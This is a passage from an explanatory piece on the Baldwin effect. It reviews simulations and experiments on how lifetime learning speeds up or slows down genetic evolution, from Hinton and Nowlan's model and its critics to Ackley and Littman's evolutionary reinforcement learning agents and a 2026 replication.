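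The likely reason is hitchhiking again. With so many correct alleles in the population, crossover has a fair chance of assembling the perfect genotype without the help of learning. If organisms can't learn, only the perfect genotype has an advantage, so it has no competition when it appears. When they can learn, an organism with 18 correct alleles and two plastic ones has a fitness of 19.9, almost as good as perfect, and such genotypes can arise in more ways. Its descendants may fill the population first, carrying their question marks with them.

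### An illusion?

Two years earlier, the same two researchers and Eörs Szathmáry had used the word "illusion" in the title of a paper about learning speeding up evolution. Santos and colleagues argued that Hinton and Nowlan's problem, supposedly hopeless without learning, can be solved without it.

Their calculation that a perfect genotype survives mating relies on the program's single cut, which leaves long stretches of genes intact. So they also tried a version in which the copying can switch between parents at any point. The perfect genotype still spreads if the chance of a switch between neighbouring genes is below about 15.6 per cent. They consider this rate very high, since real neighbouring genes are usually separated much less often. At 15 per cent, the perfect genotype reached fixation in 12 of 100 runs.

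Under the original crossover rule, a population of 1,000 non-learners that starts with half its alleles correct has a 17.2 per cent chance of ending up perfect, and takes 174 generations on average when it succeeds. The main obstacle is that drift can remove a correct allele from the population before the perfect genotype appears. A larger population is more likely to find that genotype and less likely to lose a correct allele first. With about 10,000 organisms, still less than a hundredth of the number of possible genotypes, the chance of success is 99 per cent. With 100,000, the average time is 28 generations, similar to the original runs with learning.

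Santos and colleagues estimated from this comparison that one extra organism is worth about ten learning trials, whereas Hinton and Nowlan had considered a trial almost as helpful as an organism. Even at ten to one, learning could be an efficient way to search, because each guess takes so little time and energy, but it would no longer determine whether the solution could be found at all.

They also corrected an earlier mathematical result that researchers had often cited in favour of learning. Fontanari and Meir (1990), in *The Effect of Learning on the Evolution of Asexual Populations*, had replaced simulated organisms with equations for allele frequencies and found, as the simulation had, that learning had a "drastic effect" on evolution. The equations tracked only the overall share of correct alleles, as if alleles were shuffled at random among organisms in each generation. Asexual reproduction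 doesn't shuffle alleles, so the 20 correct alleles of a perfect organism stay together.

The difference is easy to work out by hand. A perfect asexual organism leaves 20 times as many copies as any other, so the ratio of perfect to imperfect organisms grows twentyfold each generation. If a quarter of the alleles are correct at the start, about one organism in 10^12 is perfect, and after 14 or so generations only about one in a million is not. Santos and colleagues give 15 generations, compared with 520 million by the older equations. (Fontanari was an author of both papers.)

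This correction is right, but it applies to an infinite population, where some organism is perfect from the beginning. It describes how fast a solution spreads once it exists. A thousand asexual organisms with a quarter of their alleles correct would almost certainly not include a perfect one, and without mutation they would never produce one.

### Which non-learners to compare with

The papers of 2015 and 2017 treat the question marks differently in non-learners, so their results only appear to conflict. The first found that non-learners can solve the problem, and the second found that learning makes a full solution two million times as likely. In 2015, Santos and colleagues followed Maynard Smith and replaced the question marks so that non-learners had equal numbers of correct and wrong alleles. In the main comparison by Fontanari and Santos in 2017, only a quarter of the non-learners'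 alleles are correct, and a "?" is as useless to them as a 0.

| | Correct alleles at start | Chance of a fully innate solution | Average time when it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners (1,000 guesses) | 25%, plus 50% plastic | 16.7% | 2,026 generations |
| Non-learners | 50% | 17.2% | 174 generations |
| Non-learners | 25% | about 0.00001% | |

Either comparison can be defended. Replacing each "?" with a coin toss at birth gives non-learners the same odds as a learner's first guess. In that comparison, learning does not raise the chance of a fully innate solution and makes it take more than ten times as long. But if a species starts with few correct alleles and has only plasticity besides, it can reach an innate solution only through learning.

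The table does not show how often the population ends up able to do the task, whether innately or by learning. Non-learners either reach the perfect genotype or get nothing, and even with half their alleles correct they fail in about five runs out of six. Learners almost always succeed. All 20 of Harvey's populations did, usually within the first few dozen generations, and most then kept a couple of question marks for ever. Morgan and colleagues similarly conclude from the two papers and related theory that plasticity speeds up the appearance of a useful trait but slows its fixation in the genes. Together, the papers support Hinton and Nowlan's claim that learning gets a population to a difficult solution, but they give much less support to the idea that the solution will then become wholly innate.

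Santos and colleagues became more critical of the original simulation over time. In a draft of their 2015 paper, they wrote that it "showed the Baldwin effect to happen in computer simulations", but in the published version they changed "showed" to "claimed". By 2017, Fontanari and Santos wrote that the simulation had offered no evidence of the effect, before supplying the evidence themselves. They did not argue in any of these papers that the Baldwin effect is impossible in nature, which they consider an empirical question.

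Santos and colleagues are equally strict about field evidence. Dark-eyed juncos, a North American songbird, colonized coastal California with the help of a flexible breeding season, and the biologists who studied them presented this as evidence for Baldwin's proposal. Santos and colleagues object that nobody showed that the new breeding season had become genetic. Like the 50-generation graph, the case shows that flexibility was useful but not whether the second phase occurred.

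### Cooperation in place of learning

A recent variant suggests that learning itself has little to do with why the solution did not become fully innate. Houghton removed the plastic alleles and let organisms make up for each other's missing genes. Each of the 1,024 agents has 20 genes, each either 1 or 0, and the program puts the agents into groups of four. A group succeeds if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member has a 1. Successful groups stay together, the rest are reshuffled at random, and this repeats for 20 rounds. Agents whose group succeeds early are up to 20 times as likely to become parents as agents whose group never succeeds.

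Each gene starts with a 30 per cent chance of being a 1, so agents have six correct genes on average and about one group out of 256 succeeds. The average number of correct genes then rises quickly to 16, and slowly towards 20 after that. Without cooperation, the average doesn't rise.

The slow finish has the same cause as the persistent question marks. When agents have 16 correct genes on average, a random group of four has a 97 per cent chance of having all 20 between them, so an agent loses very little by lacking a few. Its partners make up for the missing ones, as a few quick guesses do in the original model.

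Houghton then added a small advantage for self-sufficiency. Whenever the program picked a parent from a group that included an agent with all 20 correct genes, it chose that agent. The average number of correct genes then rose quickly to 20. Houghton calls the demonstration simple, and he expects this kind of cooperation to matter more for behaviour than for organs, since animals can't pool parts of an eye. But his result agrees with what Fontanari and Santos found when they varied the number of guesses. In both models, the last correct genes spread faster when lacking them puts an organism at a noticeable disadvantage.

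## When does learning speed up evolution, and when does it slow it down?

Learning can expose genetic differences to selection or hide them from it. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, learning gives a genotype with ten plastic alleles a clear advantage over one with eleven, but leaves a perfect genotype with hardly any advantage over one with two plastic alleles.

The same could happen to the goats. Suppose some are born slightly wary of the poisonous plant. If they learn to avoid it after one small nibble, while most of the others eat a fatal amount before they can learn, learning widens the gap in survival between the two groups. But if every goat learns safely from a single mouthful, wary and unwary goats do about equally well, and selection on the genes for wariness almost stops. Giles Mayley of the University of Sussex named this weakening of selection the hiding effect in 1997.

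### The gain function

Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2009), in *The Influence of Learning on Evolution*, worked out a test for which of the two forces wins. They describe a genotype by a single number, x, such as how wary a goat is at birth, and compare the fitness it brings with and without learning. The gain function is the ratio of the two:

g(x) = fitness with learning / fitness without learning

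Suppose that fitness increases with a genetic value x, and that learning multiplies an organism's fitness by a factor g. If g rises with x, organisms with better genes gain proportionally more from learning, and learning speeds up evolution. If g falls as x rises, learning slows evolution down. If g is constant, learning doesn't change the speed of evolution, because an organism's share of the next generation depends only on its fitness relative to the others.

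A population of two organisms is enough to show this. One has x = 1 and the other has x = 2, so the average x is 1.5. Without learning, each organism's fitness equals its x. Organisms reproduce in proportion to their fitness.

| Effect of learning | Fitness at x = 1 | Fitness at x = 2 | Gain function | Average x after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 1 | 2 | | 1.67 |
| Adds 1 to fitness | 2 | 3 | falls from 2 to 1.5 | 1.60 |
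| Triples fitness | 3 | 6 | stays at 3 | 1.67 |
| Squares fitness | 1 | 4 | rises from 1 to 2 | 1.80 |

Learning that adds the same amount to every organism's fitness slows evolution, because less fit organisms gain proportionally more. Learning can slow evolution even when fitter organisms gain more in absolute terms. For example, if learning adds the square root of x to an initial fitness of x, an organism with fitness 4 rises to 6 and one with fitness 1 rises to 2, so the ratio between them shrinks from 4:1 to 3:1. *On the Influence of Lifetime Learning on Selection Pressure* (2006), by the same three researchers, simulated this case with populations of 100. Adding the square root of x slowed evolution, and adding the square of x sped it up.

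The 2009 proof gives the expected change over one generation exactly if learners and non-learners start with the same genotypes. Over many generations, the prediction becomes approximate because the faster population moves to a different part of the landscape. Both fitness and the gain function also have to rise or fall steadily across the range of genotypes in the population. The test therefore can't predict how long a population will take to cross a valley between two peaks, which depends on unlikely events. Paenke and colleagues suggest that learning might help a population cross by hiding differences between genotypes. If learning weakens selection towards a low peak, the population can more easily drift away and reach a higher one.

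### Spikes and hills

Hinton and Nowlan's single-spike landscape needs a small change before the test applies, because learners and non-learners must have the same genes. Paenke and colleagues split the plastic allele into two versions, one whose switch starts in the right position and one whose switch starts in the wrong position. Only learners can reset their switches. Without learning, every genotype with no 0 and at least one switch in the wrong position has a fitness of 1, so the gain function for these genotypes equals the learner's fitness. By Harvey's figures, that fitness rises from about 2 with 13 plastic alleles to more than 19 with five, so learning speeds up evolution.

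At the last step, however, the gain function drops from about 20 to 1. A genotype with nineteen 1s and one wrongly set switch has a fitness of 1 without learning and 19.96 with it, while a perfect genotype has a fitness of 20 either way. Learning therefore cuts the perfect genotype's advantage from twentyfold to 0.2 per cent. This fits the simulations in which learners found the solution easily but seldom made it wholly innate.

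Ancel (2000), in *Undermining the Baldwin expediting effect*, objected that the models in which plasticity speeds up evolution assume this kind of extreme landscape. Ancel used two modelling frameworks to show that the effect depends heavily on the shape of the landscape and the population's starting point, and concluded that plasticity "does not universally facilitate evolution". Showing that it usually slows evolution would also require knowing how common each kind of landscape is in nature. Ancel added that even where plasticity speeds up evolution, fitness doesn't necessarily rise with it, so the speed can't by itself explain why plasticity evolved.

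On an ordinary hill, the hiding effect can be very strong. In 1994 the biologist Papaj published a simulation of insects adapting to a new host plant. Each insect is born with a response between 0 and 1, where 1 is ideal, and each learning trial closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. In Paenke and colleagues' version, fitness is 1 minus the square of the insect's average shortfall over its life. With 100 trials that each close about 6 per cent of the gap, the average shortfall is a sixth of the shortfall at birth. Without learning, an insect born at 0.8 has a fitness of 0.96, and one born at 0.2 has a fitness of 0.36. With learning, their fitnesses are 0.999 and 0.982, so the first insect's advantage shrinks from 167 per cent to less than 2 per cent. Paenke and colleagues proved that in this model the gain function falls for every learning rate and number of trials.

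Learning can first speed up evolution and then slow it down in the same population. Paenke and colleagues simulated 100 organisms climbing an S-shaped landscape, which is steepest in the middle. Learning moved organisms with better genes further. The gain function rises until x reaches 0.14 and then falls. The learners pulled ahead of the non-learners until generation 159, roughly held their lead until they reached x = 0.14 in generation 184, and then began to lose it. When learning instead moved every organism the same distance, it slowed evolution throughout the climb.

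### How much training is best?

The amount of learning matters as well as the landscape. Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, evolved populations of 200 simple networks to recognize pixel images of the letters A to E. Each network had one output per letter and 196 inputs, which came from detectors for lines at four angles in each of 49 positions in the image. A genome of 490 bits set the starting weights, with two bits for each letter and position determining which of the four angles had the strongest starting connection. The networks then trained on the letters with a standard error-correcting method, and their fitness was the number of letters they recognized afterwards.

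Keesing and Stork measured how far the genes had evolved by counting how many letters the networks recognized at birth. After 100 generations, the networks scored highest if their ancestors had received an intermediate amount of training. Evolution was slowest with 500 training presentations in each lifetime, because every network then recognized all five letters whatever its genes, so better genes gave no advantage.

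They also compared two ways of distributing the same amount of training. In one, each network received 20 presentations. In the other, each received a random number between 0 and 40, averaging 20. By their estimate, the genetic algorithm performed twice as well with equal training as with none, and four times as well with unequal training. If every network gets 20 presentations, one whose genes let it learn from five has no advantage over one that needs 20. With unequal training, some networks might get only six, which is enough for the first kind but not the second.

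In these runs, networks typically scored only about 5 per cent higher after training than at birth, so most of a late generation's ability came from genes that selection had favoured in ancestors that trained. But the landscape had only one peak, and the results for each amount of training were averaged over just five runs.

### Mayley's two conditions

Keesing and Stork did not penalize their networks for learning, but limiting training had an effect similar to a penalty, because networks with poor genes ran out of time to learn. Mayley (1996), in *No Pain, No Gain*, argued that genetic assimilation requires some penalty of this kind.

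Mayley distinguished three drawbacks of learning. Learning uses energy, both to build a more complex nervous system and to run it. It takes time, during which the animal performs badly. It also involves mistakes, which may be as minor as a bird eating a bad-tasting berry or as serious as falling off a cliff. Turney added that learning is unreliable, because an animal may never have the experience it needs to learn from.

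Real animals always face such disadvantages because they have to survive while they learn. A simulated animal may not, if the program measures its performance only after learning has finished. If the program measures performance over the whole lifetime, the timing of learning can change how it affects evolution. Paenke and colleagues tested this in one of their 2006 simulations by letting learning triple every organism's final performance, which would not affect evolution if only final performance counted. With performance counted over the whole lifetime, learning sped up evolution when organisms with better genes improved early in life and the others late, and slowed it when those with better genes improved late and the others early.

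Mayley's other condition, which he called neighbourhood correlation, is that behaviours a few learning steps apart must also be a few mutations apart. If an animal can learn a behaviour in one step but would need dozens of simultaneous mutations to be born with it, the behaviour won't become innate, even if learning it has large disadvantages.

Mayley tested both conditions with genomes of 20 bits. An organism's behaviour is another string of 20 bits, and its fitness is the number of 1s in that string, so the fitness landscape is a plain slope. An organism learns by changing one bit of its behaviour from 0 to 1. In some runs learning carried no penalty, and in others an organism that learned lost half a point of fitness. Each population had 100 asexual organisms that started with similar genomes. He ran every version 20 times for 100 generations.

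In the first set of runs, the behaviour was a direct copy of the genome. When learning carried no penalty, only about 15 per cent of organisms ended up with all 20 bits innate, and nearly all the rest relied on learning. Mayley calculated that mutation alone would produce about 18 per cent, so there was no genetic assimilation. With the half-point penalty, about 90 per cent had all 20 bits innate, and new mutations accounted for the other tenth.

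Mayley also reported that learners reached the top in fewer generations than non-learners, but this doesn't show that their genes evolved faster. The program chose parents by rank, and learning with a fitness penalty adds half a point to every organism except the perfect ones, which doesn't change the ranking. The learners' average fitness was higher along the way only because of that half point. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a fitness penalty for learning makes behaviour innate, but not that learning speeds up evolution on a slope.

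In the second set of runs, Mayley scrambled the relation between genes and behaviour. The behaviour matched the genome if the genome had an even number of 1s, and was its exact opposite if the number was odd. An organism whose behaviour has nineteen 1s can learn the last one in a single step. But its genome has only one 1, so it is 19 mutations away from the genome of twenty 1s that produces the perfect behaviour innately. The first of these mutations would give the genome two 1s, an even number, so the behaviour would drop to two 1s as well. None of these populations found the solution, with or without learning. Mayley designed this as the worst case, and noted that crossover and multiple mutations would let evolution move more freely in most simulations.

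### Neural networks and development

In a neural network, many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, so a researcher can't count correct alleles as Hinton and Nowlan did. In *The rise and fall of learning*, Watson and Wiles (2002) measured genetic change indirectly, by comparing each network's response after learning with the response its inherited weights alone would have given. The networks had to eat a food that always looked the same and avoid a toxin whose appearance kept changing. Each genome contained the starting weights and a learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the weights. A high rate lets a poor network improve quickly but makes a good one overshoot, which was the cost of learning.

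The average learning rate rose for about 100 generations, until nearly the whole population could learn the task. The rate then fell sharply, while behaviour stayed good and the innate response to food improved. These are the two phases of the Baldwin effect, although the learning rate never fell to zero. Watson and Wiles had used trial runs to make the task just hard enough that only one or two of the first networks could learn it, so the result shows that the effect can occur in neural networks, but not how readily it does.

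While the learning rate was rising, innate responses became worse than random weights would be expected to produce. Watson and Wiles suggested that small starting weights leave a fast learner more room for fine adjustment. If that is right, selection at first favoured networks that were easy to teach over those that already behaved well.

In *Culture and the Baldwin Effect*, Federici (2003) argued that this preference can stop genetic assimilation altogether, even when learning is costly. In his simulation, agents on a grid gathered useful items and avoided harmful ones. Each agent inherited a neural network that estimated the reward for each move. It could also store up to 20 learned rules, which overrode the network in particular situations, and pass rules to its neighbours. Some populations evolved good innate behaviour alongside the rules, while others came to depend almost entirely on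 the rules and stayed that way.

Federici varied the number of rules that agents could pass on at each meeting from zero to 20. Passing on more rules makes learning easier, so by Mayley's argument innate behaviour should have become steadily rarer, but it became rarer at first and then more common again. Federici's explanation is that when rules spread slowly, agents need special genes for acquiring them, for instance by staying near others before starting to forage, and selection improves those genes instead of the ones for foraging. When a newborn receives all its parent's rules at once, it doesn't need such genes, and the population can more easily evolve towards innate foraging.

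The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because changing how fast rules spread also changes how good the rules become. Rules outlive the agents that discovered them and keep improving, which the knowledge of a goat that learns alone can't do. Federici also ran only 20 populations for each setting.

Another difficulty is that genes guide the growth of a real brain rather than listing its connections. *Development and the Baldwin Effect* (Downing, 2004) added a growth stage to Hinton and Nowlan's model. Each genome holds a starting string of symbols and a set of rules that can lengthen it. Some genomes work as blueprints that give nearly the whole string directly, so a single mutation can replace a plastic symbol with the correct one. Others work as recipes that grow the string from almost nothing. Changing one rule in a recipe may alter the string in many places,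 which makes learned details hard to make innate.

The kind of genome that solved the problem first depended on the target. When the 20 symbols alternated between 0 and 1, recipes were first in 42 of 50 runs and blueprints in eight. With a random target, blueprints were first 30 times and recipes once. When every second symbol was random, 30 of 50 populations succeeded with learning, compared with three of 50 without it.

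With a random target of 40 symbols and a million guesses, the two methods worked together. In a typical run, the genome specified the ends of the string, and a simple rule filled the middle with plastic symbols. The specified parts then lengthened over a few hundred generations. But the number of plastic symbols rarely fell below 18, because a million guesses are almost always enough to set 16 of them correctly, so selection hardly favours reducing the number further. The growth stage helped learners get started, but the hiding effect then kept them from evolving a fully innate solution.

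Downing (2009), in *Computational Explorations of the Baldwin Effect*, thinks that specific learned behaviour is very unlikely to become innate in a large brain. He contrasts the roughly 10^14 connections in a human brain with a genome he puts at 30,000 to 40,000 genes. He proposes a weaker form of the effect, in which genes change how a whole brain region works. For example, the descendants of chess players might be born with a good memory for sequences but no knowledge of openings. He also suggests that evolution could shift brain growth and rapid learning to earlier in life, when genes have more control. He offers both as ideas for future simulations.

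### The fruit fly experiment

Fruit flies have real nervous systems and breed fast enough for an experiment on evolution. In *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) let flies lay eggs on either of two jellies, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice. They bred some lines only from eggs laid on pineapple and others only from eggs laid on orange.

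Half the lines selected for each fruit also had a chance to learn. For the first three hours, the wrong jelly contained quinine, which flies find very unpleasant. The experimenters then supplied fresh jelly without quinine, and took the eggs for the next generation from a later period. Each kind started with eight lines, and each line had 150 adults per generation.

After 23 generations, Mery and Kawecki tested flies that had never met quinine, to measure their innate preference. Paenke and colleagues, who included Kawecki, give the share of eggs on the favoured fruit:

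| Favoured fruit | At the start | After selection without learning | After selection with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Orange | 58% | 72% | 66% |

Learning sped up the evolution of an innate preference for pineapple but slowed it for orange.

The flies' ability to learn evolved too. The original flies showed no detectable learning under these conditions, but the lines with a chance to learn became better at it. The right fruit never changed, so an unchanging environment can favour learning, at least for a while. In the pineapple lines, innate preference and learning ability improved together, so selection for better learners doesn't always hold back innate behaviour the way it did in some of Federici's populations.

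The gain function could explain the opposite results. Learning must have given proportionally more help to flies with a stronger innate preference in the pineapple lines, and proportionally less in the orange lines. Paenke and colleagues propose that this happened because the lines started with different innate preferences, 42 per cent for pineapple and 58 per cent for orange, and learning helps most when innate preference is near the middle. A fly that strongly prefers the wrong fruit rarely tries the right one, so it has little chance to discover its mistake, while a fly that strongly prefers the right fruit has little left to learn. The gain function would then rise from 42 per cent, peak somewhere around 50, and be falling by 58.

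They simulated flies with a gain function of this shape and obtained the same pattern, with learning helping selection for pineapple and hindering selection for orange. But they had chosen the shape to fit the experiment and made it as steep as they could around the starting points, so the match shows only that the explanation could work. The explanation also assumes that flies learn about both fruits in the same way. The fruits clearly differed, because without learning, selection moved innate preference by 14 percentage points towards orange and six towards pineapple. A more direct test would be to give the same training to flies with different innate preferences and measure how much each group gains.

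## What happens when evolution supplies the goals that guide learning?

The fruit flies in Mery and Kawecki's experiment learned which jelly to avoid because they were born disliking quinine. In most of the simulations described so far, the programmer decides what counts as success, and evolution can't change it. In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman, two researchers at the American telephone laboratory Bellcore, instead described agents whose genomes specify their goals as well as their behaviour. An agent that inherits a wrong goal can learn behaviour that makes it starve.

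### Death as a teacher

Natural selection provides very little information to learn from. Kevin Kelly, who interviewed Ackley for the popular science book *Out of Control*, explains this by comparing teachers. A strong teacher tells the learner the answer, while a weaker one doesn't know the material but can tell when a guess is right or getting closer. Ackley decided that death was the "dumbest, least informative teacher" he was looking for.

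An animal can't learn from its own death, which wouldn't show which of its thousands of acts was the mistake anyway. It needs an earlier signal that it treats as bad from birth, as the goats do with illness. According to Mitchell's *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (1996), Ackley and Littman wanted to see whether evolution could produce agents that behave well and also judge correctly which situations are good or dangerous for them. They called the method evolutionary reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards and punishments, and here each agent generates its own.

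### The world and the genome

The agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores that hunt them, trees to hide in and walls they can bump into. Ackley and Littman reported few of their settings and published no code. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, stating every setting and publishing their code, so the details here come from their version.

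The simulated world is a grid of 100 by 100 cells. An agent can store up to 100 units of energy and spends 0.3 on each move, so a full store lasts 333 moves. Eating a plant fills the store, and meat from a corpse adds 50 units. A carnivore's attack or a collision with a wall removes a tenth of an agent's full health. Agents see four cells in each direction, while carnivores see six. An agent in a tree is invisible to carnivores, but it can't go anywhere until it climbs down. An agent dies when its energy or health reaches zero.

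An agent with enough energy (60 units in the rebuilt world) can reproduce, which uses 50 units. It copies its genome with occasional mutations, or two nearby agents combine theirs by crossover. How many offspring an agent leaves therefore depends on everything that happens to it, rather than on a formula that assigns fitness. Mitchell contrasts this with the fixed fitness formula in Hinton and Nowlan's model.

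An agent can only move to one of the four neighbouring cells, and where it moves determines whether it eats, hides or collides with something. Each agent has two simple neural networks, which receive the same 28 inputs. For each of the four directions, six inputs represent the nearest empty cell, wall, plant, tree, carnivore and agent. The other four inputs are the agent's health, its energy, whether it is in a tree, and a constant.

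The evaluation network uses 28 weights to turn these inputs into a single score for how good the situation is. The action network needs 56 weights because it has two outputs, which specify the move as a two-digit binary code. The genome encodes each of the 84 weights in four bits, for a total of 336 bits.

The evaluation weights stay the same for life. Learning changes only the action weights, and children don't inherit the changes. In a separate experiment with about a million simulated individuals, Ackley and Littman tried Lamarckian inheritance. Kelly reports that the Lamarckian version found solutions almost twice as good as the Darwinian version's.

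### One time step

At each time step, an agent goes through the following cycle, as Mitchell describes it:

1. The evaluation network scores the current situation.
2. The program subtracts the previous step's score from this one.
3. If the score has risen, the program adjusts the action network so that the last move becomes more likely in the situation where the agent made it. If the score has fallen, it makes that move less likely.
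4. The adjusted action network chooses the next move.

Suppose an agent has an evaluation weight of +3 on each of its four plant inputs and zero on everything else. In the rebuilt world, a plant in the next cell gives an input of 1, which falls with distance to 0.5 at four cells and is zero beyond that. A plant three cells to the east gives an input of 0.67, so the score is 2. If the agent happens to step east, the plant is two cells away, the input is 0.83 and the score rises to 2.5. This rise makes the agent more likely to go east the next time it sees a plant there. A step west would have lowered the score to 1.5 and made going west less likely.

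An agent with weights of −3 on the same inputs would instead learn from the same steps to avoid plants. Hunger could not correct this goal, because nothing that happens during an agent's life changes its evaluation network. The goal disappears only if agents that have it leave too few offspring.

Even the first agent's goal has a flaw. When the agent eats the plant, the plant disappears from view and the score drops from 3 to 0, so the program penalizes the move that fed the agent. A large enough positive weight on energy would fix this, because eating also fills the energy store. A useful goal therefore requires several weights that work together.

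The action network's outputs are partly random, so an agent sometimes tries a move it hasn't learned to favour. After a reward, the program repeats the adjustment up to 20 times, stopping once the network produces the rewarded move again. After a punishment, it stops once the network produces a different move.

### Which populations lasted longest

Ackley and Littman compared five versions of the model. The first combined evolution and learning. The second used evolution alone, so agents kept their inherited action weights for life, and the third used learning alone, so genomes didn't evolve. In the fourth, agents had fixed random weights, and in the fifth, they ignored their inputs and moved at random. Ackley and Littman ran each version 100 times, stopping each run when every agent had died or a million time steps had passed, and recorded when each population became extinct.

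Populations that combined evolution and learning lasted longest, but those with learning alone came close. Mitchell and Forrest describe populations with evolution alone as far behind. About 60 per cent of the evolution-only populations were extinct by step 1,500. They did hardly better than agents with fixed random weights, and both groups did considerably worse than agents that had no network and moved at random.

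The 1991 chapter gave no margins of error or statistical tests for these comparisons. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials of each version, with the same starting conditions across versions, and stopped each trial after 2,000 steps.

| Version | Mean survival (steps) | Median survival (steps) | Populations alive at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 888 | 12.0% |
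| Learning alone | 1,015 | 844 | 8.7% |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | 799 | 3.3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 766 | 3.3% |
| Evolution alone | 837 | 748 | 2.3% |

The main results are the same. Evolution and learning combined do best, learning alone is a close second, and evolution alone does worse than random movement. The gap of 61 steps between the combination and learning alone is nearly six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 trials of each version, the same gap would have been smaller than its standard error. The original experiment may therefore have been too small to establish the slight advantage it reported, although its much longer runs make a direct comparison difficult.

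Agents with fixed random weights are the exception. They did considerably worse than agents that moved at random in 1991, but slightly but clearly better in 2026. In 2026 they also outlasted the agents that evolved without learning by 69 steps, whereas Ackley and Littman had found little difference between these two groups.

In the new figures, evolution raised mean survival by 61 steps among agents that learn and lowered it by 69 steps among agents that don't. Learning raised mean survival by 109 steps without evolution and by 239 steps with it.

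A high mutation rate may be one reason for the harm. Mitchell describes the original rate as low, but Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo set theirs at 0.05. If that rate applies to each weight separately, about four of a child's 84 weights differ from its parent's, and selection may be unable to preserve a good action network against so much change. Agents that learn can repair some of the damage to their action weights during their lives. Running the open code with a lower mutation rate would test this explanation.

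Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo had to choose the mutation rate and many other settings without guidance from the original, which did not specify the learning rates or formally define the network inputs. The two worlds were probably not equally harsh. In 1991, about 40 per cent of the populations with evolution alone were still alive at step 1,500, while in the rebuilt world half had died out by step 748. The new results show that the main ranking holds under different settings, but where the two experiments' results differ, nobody can yet say which setting is responsible.

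The limit of 2,000 steps, which Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo imposed because of their hardware, is more restrictive, since the original runs could last 500 times as long. A short run favours learning, which helps at once, over evolution, which needs generations to work. The limit also lowers the mean survival times, because a population still alive at the end counts as having lasted exactly 2,000 steps. This affects the combination of evolution and learning most, since 12 per cent of its populations reached the limit, so its real lead over learning alone is probably larger than 61 steps. 2,000 steps are also far too few to show the slow changes in the genes for goals and behaviour that Ackley and Littman observed over millions of steps.

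Their written description of the survival curves also conflicts with their tables. The description places learning alone among the worst versions, but the tables put it second among the neural networks. The tables are consistent with one another and with the statistical tests, so the description is probably wrong.

It is also unclear what "learning alone" meant in 1991. Mitchell says that these agents did not reproduce. In that case, a population could only shrink, and it lasted as long as its longest-lived member. That could be a long time, since Kelly reports that successful individuals in Ackley's world lived for 25,000 steps. Agents that did not reproduce would also have had an unfair advantage, because they spent no energy on reproducing and had no offspring competing with them for plants. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe their version as learning without "evolutionary inheritance", which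 would also fit a world where newborn agents receive fresh random weights.

### Are goals easier to specify than actions?

Ackley and Littman explained the success of learning alone by suggesting that "it is easier to generate a good evaluation function than a good action function." On this view, some agents in a random starting population happen to have useful goals, and learning then supplies the behaviour, whereas evolution alone has the harder task of finding the behaviour directly. Mitchell presents this as speculation, restating it as the idea that useful goals are easier to specify than useful ways of achieving them.

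A rough count for the task of finding food shows why this is plausible. It is good to be near a plant whichever side it is on, so an evaluation network needs positive weights on the four plant inputs and on energy. If random weights are positive half the time, one network in 32 has all five. The right move, however, depends on where the plant is. An action network has to connect each of the four plant inputs to the correct two-digit code, which takes eight weights with the right sign, and only one random network in 256 has them. Among 100 random genomes, about three would contain the goal, but there would be only about one chance in three that any contained the behaviour. (The sizes of the weights matter too, and agents also have to deal with carnivores and walls, so the real odds are different.)

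The fairest evidence for the claim is the comparison between learning alone and fixed random weights. Neither involves evolution, so a learning agent does well only if its random goals are good enough to learn from, and an agent with fixed weights does well only if its random behaviour is good enough to live on. Learning alone did better in both experiments. But the programmers designed the learning method, which a species would have to evolve as well. The result therefore shows that a random goal combined with a ready-made way of pursuing it works better than random behaviour.

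Learning might also help without good goals, simply by changing what an agent does. An agent with fixed weights that walks into a wall sees nearly the same thing afterwards, so it tends to walk into the wall again, losing health each time. Almost any change to its weights could free it. This may be why agents with fixed weights did so badly in 1991, since agents that move at random don't stay stuck for long. But getting unstuck is probably not the only benefit of learning, because learners also outlasted the random movers, by 151 steps in the rebuilt world. Rewarding and punishing agents at random would be a good test, because their behaviour would keep changing without being influenced by their goals. If these agents did as well as ordinary learners, Ackley and Littman's explanation would be wrong.

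Another explanation is that learning gets more feedback than evolution. The textbook chapter *Learning to Act* points out that evolutionary methods evaluate an agent's behavior as a whole, after it has finished, so they detect a single bad choice only very indirectly. Reinforcement learning can adjust after every action. By the time an agent has used up a full store of energy without eating, it has received several hundred rewards and punishments, while selection has received one result. This is surely part of why learning is faster than evolution, and it would be even if goals were no easier to specify than actions. But an agent's rewards come entirely from its own evaluation network, and if the goal is bad, more feedback only makes the agent's behavior worse sooner. Frequent feedback can explain the success of learning alone only if useful goals are fairly common among random genomes, so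 this explanation also depends on Ackley and Littman's.

The populations that evolved without learning may also have had too little time to adapt, since most of them died within 1,500 steps, when selection had hardly begun. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about how well evolution alone could shape behaviour in a safer world or with a larger starting population.

Another part of the difficulty comes from the kind of network. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo mainly wanted to replace both neural networks with decision lists, each made of two ordered if-then rules with adjustable conditions. With these lists, evolution alone lasted 1,013 steps on average, much longer than random movement and about as long as neural networks that learned. Learning alone lasted 1,149 steps and the combination 1,277. So evolution alone doesn't have to be worse than moving at random. But they did not test decision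 lists with fixed random settings, so their results don't show whether evolution improved the lists or random ones were already good. Learning alone still beat evolution alone by 136 steps, so that part of the 1991 result does not depend on neural networks.

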